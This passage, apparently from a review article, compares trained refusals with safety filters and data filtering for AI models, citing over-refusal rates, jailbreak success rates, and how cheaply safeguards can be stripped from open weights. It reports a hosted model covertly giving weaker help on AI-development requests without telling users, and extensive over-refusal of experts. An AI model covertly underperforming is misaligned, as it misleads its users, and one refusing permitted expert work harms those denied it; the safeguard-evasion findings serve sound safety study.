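Wrong refusals fell by 20 to 25 percentage points. The reason-only models were slightly less safe on these direct requests, but not on four tests that include adversarially worded requests, where they gave harmful help 13% to 20% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for the other models. Wrong refusals also fell in larger models, from 48% to 29% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 51% to 24% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

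Average scores on six tests of general ability differed by no more than 1.3 points in any of the four smaller models, but some individual scores differed by much more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 76.1% with the opening and 69.2% without it. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 52.3% to 46.5%, while Mistral's rose.

Further experiments on Llama suggest why the opening does harm. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model still refused 55% of the harmless prompts, although that phrase is not a refusal. Using fifteen differently worded refusals instead of one stock style brought the rate to 45%, and moving the refusal to the end of the response brought it to 44%. A model apparently learns to produce a familiar opening whenever a request contains something alarming, and the rest of the response follows from that opening. This fits the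 finding by Fu and colleagues that the first few words largely determine whether a model complies.

In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only where a harmful request contained a chosen word. When the word was "steal", the share of harmless "steal" prompts that Llama answered fell from 64% to 52%. Llama's answer rate on harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose, so the results only partly support their conclusion that the damage stayed with the chosen word.

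How specific the reasons are also matters. Llama refused 25% of the harmless prompts when each reason named the act that made the request harmful, and 37% when the reasons used only general phrases such as "this kind of behavior."

These results are better evidence about one cause of over-refusal than about how to improve current models. Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a fuller, undisclosed recipe, refused only 17% of the same harmless prompts, against 35% for the copy trained only on reasons. Its safety results were mixed. It answered fewer of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct than that copy did (4% against 6%), but more of those in AdvBench (7% against 2%). The harmless prompts were also like the balloon example, which is easier to recognize as harmless than most requests from a virologist.

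### Training on both sides of a line

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, take up requests that share a subject and differ in purpose. They imagine a deployer, such as the maker of a civics tutor, that wants an open-weight model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same politics. They trained Qwen3 8B in three steps:

1. A language model turns each political prompt into a pair. One member asks for facts or explanation, and the other for propaganda or targeted persuasion.
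2. Qwen answers the prompts itself, with an added instruction to refuse the persuasive ones. A guard model, WildGuard, checks the refusals.
3. Training makes those refusals more probable. On the factual prompts, it instead penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of its original self.

This is a form of self-distillation, since the model learns from its own output. The penalty in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over every possible next token v:

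D = Σ p₀(v) · log[p₀(v) / p(v)]

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the token and p is the trained model's. D is zero when the two probabilities are always equal, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the frozen copy.

In one run, training on refusal examples alone raised refusals of the persuasive prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison on 1,539 new pairs, adding about 5,000 factual halves of pairs to the training data cut wrong refusals of factual prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of persuasive prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered 443 more factual questions and 64 more requests for persuasion.

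In a second model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, wrong refusals also fell, from 82.0% to 28.7%, while correct refusals fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. However, the improvement was mostly limited to prompts like those in the pairs. In the matching run on Qwen, wrong refusals on the pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the model refused 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts both before and after. A developer would therefore need separate pairs for malware analysis, toxicology and every other field in which experts meet refusals. WildGuard also scored refusals in the final test, so some of its errors may have carried over from the training data into the results.

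One of the pairs consists of a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a request to argue that the force's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many citizens would call the second request ordinary political speech. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that where to draw the line is a choice about values, to be made for each deployment. With open weights, a deployer can draw it through further training, so this work gives some support to Hartford's wish for composable limits, even though the limits end up in the weights.

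### When the expert and the misuser send the same words

The two members of a pair always differ in wording, so a model can learn to tell them apart. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a question for which this is impossible, because whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why. The question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity.

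Suppose 200 people send a model exactly this question, and 10 of them mean harm. The model sees 200 identical texts. If it has some randomness in its output and answers 70% of the time, the expected result is:

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 190 experts | 133 | 57 |
| 10 misusers | 7 | 3 |

It refuses 30% of each group. A stricter or more lenient model changes both rows together. If q is the probability that the model answers, it wrongly refuses a share 1 − q of the experts and wrongly answers a share q of the misusers, and the two error rates always add up to one:

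(1 − q) + q = 1

On the political pairs, by contrast, the error rates after training were 4.16% and 12.28%, which add up to about 16%. No training method can bring the sum below 100% for identical texts, because there is no difference between them to learn.

A safe completion changes how the model answers, but everyone who sends the question still gets the same range of answers, so leaving out a detail to keep it from the 10 misusers also keeps it from the 190 experts.

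Training can still help a developer choose the best single policy for each question. Let B be the benefit of answering one expert and H the harm from answering one misuser. Answering all 200 is worthwhile if 190B is greater than 10H, or H is less than 19B. This is probably true for a question about removing malware, but probably not for one about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), written for hosted models, similarly tells the model to consider how likely harm is, given the plausible reasons behind a request. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes judging security requests without regard to the user's stated intent, by comparing their value to attackers with their value to defenders and considering how often legitimate users would make them. A model that follows such rules well will refuse fewer experts overall, but any reasonable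 policy will still refuse some.

The context of a request gives a model some help in telling experts from misusers. An expert can describe her laboratory, paste in her data or explain her project over several messages, and a careless misuser may not bother to imitate her. How much this helps depends on how many misusers take the trouble. But Wybitul points out that users supply all of this context themselves and can make it up. If a model is more likely to answer when the explanation is convincing, it also favours people who write convincingly, whatever their purpose. In the cyber-defence contest, mentioning authorisation did not help even honest users.

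Information that the user cannot simply type can separate a legitimate expert from someone else who sends the same request. OpenAI compares how its hosted model GPT-5.5 handles one request from an ordinary account and from an account approved for security work. The request is to build a working demonstration of a published flaw, to check that a repair holds. The service flags the ordinary account's chat as a possible cybersecurity risk. A provider could in principle put a verified note about the user in the standing instructions, where the user cannot edit it, and train the model to use the note. But someone who runs downloaded weights writes the standing instructions herself, so the model cannot distinguish a verified note from an invented one.

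## How filters compare with trained refusals

Like the model, a filter that has only the text of a conversation cannot distinguish a legitimate expert from anyone else who sends the same request. It could still make fewer mistakes than trained refusals, because it can check the answer as well as the question. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's filters, which guard hosted models, but researchers have also tested guard models that anyone can download.

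### From written rules to a blocked answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter that Anthropic built against help with chemical weapons. The method has five steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Some rules name forbidden subjects, such as making or acquiring the most tightly controlled chemicals. Others name permitted ones, such as school chemistry, common medicines and the workings of batteries.
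2. A helpful-only model writes requests on both kinds of subject, along with answers to them.
3. Language models translate and reword these examples, so that the filter learns to recognize a subject in many forms.
4. Staff train two small language models on the labelled examples and on a pool of ordinary harmless text. One scores the user's prompt and the other scores the answer.
5. Staff choose a threshold, the score above which the service blocks the exchange.

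The output filter produces a new score after every token. The score pₜ estimates, from the first t tokens, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service stops the answer at the first token for which

pₜ > τ

where τ is the threshold. The user keeps whatever appeared before that point, so the filter has to act early. When Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to attempts at getting round the safeguards, harmful information had got out before the cut in 1.17% of cases.

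The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 harmless exchanges and 1,000 harmful ones, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 15 |

A school might set the filter's threshold at 0.2 and a malware laboratory at 0.9, with the same filter and model. Trained refusals have no such setting, although standing instructions can make some models much stricter. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two filters and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. One limit was that the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

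Better training data can reduce both false positives and missed attacks, whereas moving a filter's threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Adding examples of permitted subjects to the training data improved the filter's detection of attacks by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false positives. Similarly, training a model on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones makes its refusals more precise.

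Sharma and colleagues also found that a base model was a better starting point for a filter than a finished assistant. They suspect safety tuning had taught the assistant to treat all talk of explosives, for example, as harmful, while this filter was meant to catch only chemical weapons.

### Attacks stopped and conversations interrupted

The first version of Anthropic's filter was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting answers to all ten of its dangerous questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total trying, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to use.

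For a second version, aimed only at chemical weapons, the developers added many more permitted subjects to the rules and reset the thresholds. They tested it on attempts to bypass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, using methods kept out of the filters' training. The model refused 14% of the attempts with trained refusals alone, and the system refused over 95% with the filters added. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and computing costs by 23.7%.

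The 14% figure comes from a difficult test for trained refusals. Many of the attempts used published methods for getting past them, and the researchers had discarded any attempt that failed on a helpful-only model. The test also included some attempts designed to defeat filters.

A smaller experiment adds the safeguards one at a time. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the prize contest and measured how often each set-up gave a harmful answer:

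| Set-up | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filter | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusals, no filter | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and an input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training prevented about two successes per hundred attempts, and the filters prevented most of the rest. The low figure in the first row suggests that many of the prompts no longer asked for anything very harmful, probably because the contestants had softened them to get past the filters. Such prompts would also give a model less reason to refuse. Anthropic added its filters to a model that already had trained refusals, so these figures do not measure how well filters work alone.

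The best direct comparison of wrong refusals uses 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters nearly doubled the refusals a chemist would encounter, and the increase was about nine times as large as on ordinary traffic. Some of the blocks may have been correct, because the researchers selected the conversations by subject and did not check each one for harmful intent.

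The filters wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are hard enough to challenge specialists. Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference to the filters' limited understanding of technical text, and found that larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes and caught as many attacks. This is a problem for experts, because a provider saves money by making the filter smaller than the model it guards.

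### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new system's main filter reads an answer together with the question, because some answers are harmful only given what the user asked. To save money, the service runs this filter on only a small part of the traffic.

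The first check is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps any number into that range. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering the probe.

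When the probe's score is high, the service passes the exchange to the main filter and combines the two scores with almost equal weight. It blocks the exchange only if the combined score is too high. Many false alarms from the probe are therefore tolerable, provided that the second stage clears them.

The saving follows from simple arithmetic. Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that need both. The average cost per exchange is

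C = c₁ + e · c₂

In an earlier two-stage design, the first check was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ = 1, then C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so C is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

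In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Comparing that with the earlier figure of 0.38 percentage points makes the redesign look more precise than it was, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with current methods. The two-stage design without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The clear gain is in efficiency, as the final system needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the rebuilt older one did. If the older one added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

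The successor also seems harder to defeat, though the evidence is thinner. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt older design. One success is too few to measure a rate with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its trained refusals throughout, so the successor, like the first system, supplemented those refusals rather than replacing them.

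### What 0.05% could mean for a pathogen researcher

The 0.05% includes exchanges the filter was right to flag, so the share of traffic it wrongly flagged must be lower. That is close to zero for most users, but it is very weak evidence of how often the filter wrongly flags a small group whose work resembles misuse.

Of a million exchanges, 0.05% is 500. Suppose that pathogen researchers account for 1,000 of the million exchanges and for half of the flags. This split is an illustration, not a measurement:

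| | Exchanges | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen researchers | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The filter blocks a quarter of the researchers' work but flags only about one in 4,000 exchanges from other users. In general, if a group makes up a share w of the traffic and the filter flags a share f of all traffic, it can flag at most f/w of that group's exchanges. Here the limit is 0.0005/0.001, or 50%. The published average is consistent with that limit, but also with flags falling evenly on everyone, in which case the researchers would lose about one exchange in 2,000.

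There is some reason to think that wrongful refusals fall unevenly across users. The 2025 filters blocked 26% of the hard chemistry questions while adding less than half a percentage point to refusals on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, but they don't give the size of the difference. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing flag rates for each profession or subject. Trained refusals raise the same problem, because a model without a filter could have a low average refusal rate and still refuse virologists often.

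### Guard models that anyone can download

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers cannot add Anthropic's filters to it. It can install an open guard model or use none, and the choice of guard matters a great deal.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 of these guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four small models produced in response. The harmful prompts came from an existing safety test and the harmless ones from WildChat. Three large language models labelled every text safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people stepped in when the models could not point to supporting words.

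The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked texts that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that blocks everything has perfect recall but poor precision. Here are the scores for six of the guards, in percent:

| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Most common kind of error |
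|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | Evenly balanced on prompts |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | Not singled out |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | Fairly balanced on answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 81.4 | Lets harmful text through |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 | Lets harmful text through |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 57.9 | Blocks harmless text |

Of the 18 guards, PolyGuard was the best balanced on prompts and YuFeng-XGuard on answers. PolyGuard wrongly blocked 9.11% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.58% of the harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard wrongly blocked 14.76% of the harmless answers and missed 10.60% of the harmful ones. Google's ShieldGemma blocked harmless content at a far higher rate than it missed harmful content, and gpt-oss-safeguard had the opposite imbalance.

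If the 9% false-positive rate on prompts like these held for ordinary requests, a guard would block about 91,000 in every million, which would be very disruptive. Anthropic's system flags 500. But Anthropic's filter screens only for help with a few kinds of weapon, while the guards in this test had to cover nine broad categories, including hate speech and bad financial advice. Such broad categories are difficult to apply. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard classed a harmless request for an overview of investment products as a request for unqualified advice. A deployer would do better to give a guard a narrow policy suited to the actual risk than to switch on every category at once.

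Of the 18 guards, 16 scored higher on prompts than on answers, and the average F1 was 75.8% for prompts and 70.5% for answers. An output filter has more evidence than an input filter, but it has to judge a longer and more varied text. The prompts may also have been unusually easy to sort, since the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. Experts' requests would be harder to sort because they can look like either kind.

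OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard measures how often the model judges a text correctly under every one of several policies supplied together. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, the smaller one for 43.6%, and a filter that OpenAI keeps for its own services for 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher, because one error makes the whole text count as wrong. If there were five policies and errors under each were independent, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI did not report false positives and false negatives separately, so an expert cannot tell from these figures how often the model would wrongly flag her work.

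Reasoning about a written policy also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI says such checks have used up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches. The company often starts a launch with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns what people ask.

### An open-weight model with and without a guard

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a nearly direct comparison on an open-weight model. They measured how often Qwen3 8B answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones, first with its trained refusals alone and then with different guards in front of it. The harmful prompts came in six versions, each reworded by a different method for getting past safeguards. The researchers wrote the 320 harmless prompts to resemble the harmful ones.

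| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B alone | 1–2% | 77–94% |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 29–67% |
| With GuardReasoner | 7% | 8–61% |
| With WildGuard | 12% | 25–50% |

Every guard stopped many harmful prompts that the model would have answered, but also refused more harmless ones than the model did. The model itself was very permissive, so a legitimate user would notice the guard more than the safety tuning. The test somewhat favours the guards because the researchers used the target model's replies to decide whether each rewording worked. It also covers only one small model. In a test described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts, and a guard in front of a less cautious model might well refuse fewer.

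Filters did worse with agents. Earlier filters refused between 28% and 85% of a set of harmless agent tasks that resemble harmful ones. Choi and colleagues brought the rate down to between 7% and 14% with their own filter, which keeps a memory of past attacks. Each entry describes a harmful request and a similar harmless one that the filter should allow. The improvement came from giving the filter examples of both, which has also helped with refusal training and with Anthropic's rules.

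### Claude Fable 5 and the security researchers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, a user who slips slightly past the filter is still likely to get only harmless help, but the filter also blocks more ordinary work.

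Security researchers objected that same month, Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. The programmer Willison (2026) relayed one case from the security specialist Katie Moussouris, in which researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues and it refused. Reviewing code is a large part of defenders' work. Moussouris's account does not establish whether a filter or the model's own training caused the refusal.

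The complaints are separate from the US export order that took the model offline on 12 June. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reported experts' fears that the order could backfire on defenders, but losing access to a whole model is not evidence of how accurate its filters are. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software flaws, and the order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks their method in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

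AI researchers had a different complaint, which was that Fable 5 could detect requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologized and promised to make these interventions visible. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be sturdier because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

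Biologists were the most affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It accepted the false positives because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. On 7 August it announced that biology interventions had fallen by about 85% in its tests. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

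The August change helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and gave clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Interventions fell by 85% overall but may hardly have fallen for virologists, so the average can mislead here, as it did with the 0.05%.

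Anthropic keeps that limit because useful and dangerous biology often involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

The episode is weak evidence that filters are inherently inaccurate, because Anthropic chose to make these filters overcautious. It is better evidence that the developer controls a filter's errors. Anthropic could loosen its biology filter within two months without retraining Fable 5, and it could tighten its cybersecurity filter in under three weeks, but the security researchers could change neither filter. Anthropic did reduce the effect on users by sending blocked requests to another Claude model, at first Opus 4.8, so that many would get a weaker answer instead of none.

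### The responders at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's responders tried to use leading hosted models to analyse the log. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code.

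The responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials from leaving the company.

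Here a safeguard failed legitimate experts while they were responding to a break-in. Their material consisted of the attacker's own commands, so a system that judged only the text had good reason to block it. A careful output filter could in principle have allowed the work, because a timeline of a break-in is much less dangerous than the tools used to carry it out. But Hugging Face does not name the providers or say whether separate filters or the models' own refusals blocked the work, so critics of filters and critics of safety tuning can both cite the case.

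The Hugging Face case also gives limited support to the idea that safety tuning makes open-weight models useless for security. Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, and if its responders used the official version, the model's trained refusals did not prevent the analysis. With open weights, the responders could choose a model that would do the analysis and run it without a provider's filters.

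Hugging Face does not know whether the attacker used a hosted model or an open-weight one. It points out that no usage policy restrained the attacker in either case, while a usage policy delayed its own staff. But it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. That is practical for a company with its own hardware and staff who know how to run large models, but a small hospital in the middle of a break-in may have neither.

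### The two safeguards side by side

The evidence on filters comes mostly from hosted models, and in nearly every test the model behind the filter also had trained refusals. With that reservation, the two compare as follows:

| | Trained refusals | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refused 14% of attempts in Anthropic's 2025 test | Raised that to over 95% when added to trained refusals |
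| Harmless requests | From almost no wrong refusals to nearly all, depending on the model and subject | Few on ordinary traffic, but 26% of hard chemistry questions in 2025 |
| Computing cost | Mostly paid once, during training | Paid on every exchange: 23.7% extra in 2025, probably much less with a cheap first check |
| Ease of change | The developer must retrain the model, and copies already downloaded stay as they were | The operator can move a threshold or edit a policy at once, or retrain a small filter in weeks |
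| Information available | The conversation and standing instructions | The same text and the model's answer, plus anything the operator knows about the account |

Filters are better than trained refusals at stopping determined misuse, and they are easier to change. Nobody has shown that they wrongly refuse experts less often. The closest thing to a fair test is Anthropic's set of chemistry conversations, where each safeguard refused about the same share. Even there, the filters were applied only to what the model had already agreed to answer.

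A proper experiment would compare helpful-only and refusal-trained versions of the same model, each with and without a filter. Sharma and colleagues measured attacks on three of these four versions, leaving out the filtered helpful-only model, which Hartford and others would like deployers to adopt. Researchers would give all four the same requests, including real ones from malware analysts, virologists and toxicologists, and specialists would judge which answers were useful and which were dangerous. The researchers would set the filter's threshold so that the filtered helpful-only model answered as many harmful requests as the unfiltered refusal-trained model. They could then count how many experts each of these two models turned away.

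## What protection is left once the weights are public

On a hosted service, filters stop far more misuse than trained refusals do, and the provider can adjust them at any time. Open weights remove both advantages, because the person running the model decides whether to use a filter. That person can also alter the model until it no longer refuses, and developers can only hope to make this laborious. A review by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, concludes that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

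Removing trained refusals takes little work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b, kept in-house by OpenAI, that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on tests such as GPQA. Casper and colleagues report that third parties have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

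### Whom refusals and filters still protect

Someone who downloads a model and uses it as it comes still gets its refusals, and some developers have judged these fairly well. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores on FORTRESS, a benchmark with adversarial requests and harmless ones. Higher is better in both columns:

| Model | Adversarial requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
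| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Fable 5's low score on harmless requests is consistent with Anthropic's decision to make its filters overcautious. Kimi K2.6 scored 97.2%, yet it refused nine in ten ordinary protein-design tasks, so a biologist can infer very little from a good score about whether a model will help with their work.

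Thinking Machines Lab warns that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. It urges developers to add a filter such as Llama Guard, especially in consumer products. Developers who don't add one leave their customers with these known gaps.

A deployer can also weaken the refusals by accident. Many companies train a model further on their own documents, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which such ordinary training caused fairly safe models to behave harmfully.

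Neither safeguard does much against a determined misuser. Hardware requirements may slow him down, since even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, spread over four or more data-centre chips. But gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, and hardware costs burden a small laboratory as much as an attacker. A model might still offer some protection against someone who intends to cause a pandemic if it doesn't know enough to be useful to him.

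### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can produce such a model by filtering its pretraining data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers built a filter with two stages:

1. A list of key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on potentially dangerous biology, catches any document that contains at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass.
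2. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, reads the documents that the list caught and removes those it judges hazardous.

The strictest version removed every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase of more specialized training. A looser version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents, because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

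O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that hides the choices. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

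The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text, which a deployer might do in good faith to customize a model, did not restore the missing material. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects.

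Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. Filtering also does not stop a model from using a dangerous document that the user supplies. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on biology questions when given the relevant passage. They argue that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds less in that case.

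These were small, unpolished models, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Later work suggests that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical text word by word instead of by whole document. Models with 1.8 billion parameters then needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn the same amount of medicine, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

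### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the harder part. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The protection therefore depends mostly on the scarcity of data and skill.

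Data for specialized biology models are easy to find because public databases hold the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of ESM-2, a family of protein models, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others, and the gap grew with model size. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a similar result for Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Less than an hour on one chip restored the missing ability.

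Only one person has to restore a model's missing knowledge. That person can then publish the restored model for anyone to download, as third parties already do with models whose refusals they have removed.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to raise the price by making the model actively bad at the unwanted subject. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in. Ordinary training moves the weights θ so as to reduce the error ℓ in predicting text. After every 50 such steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter had removed. In simplified form:

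θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

Here η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much higher each model's prediction error was than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text each model then needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers.

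| Method | Added error, general text | Added error, biology questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single words | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| RMU, unlearning after pretraining | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took 20 times as long with suppression, though the advantage over filtering alone was only threefold in the smallest model tested. But 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. A twentyfold increase from such a small amount of training will not deter a well-funded attacker, though it may stop someone who has only a handful of documents.

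### What an expert loses

Whoever controls a model can lift a trained refusal for a virologist whose credentials they have checked, because the model can still do what it was trained to refuse. If the model never learned virology, lifting the refusal won't give her access to that knowledge.

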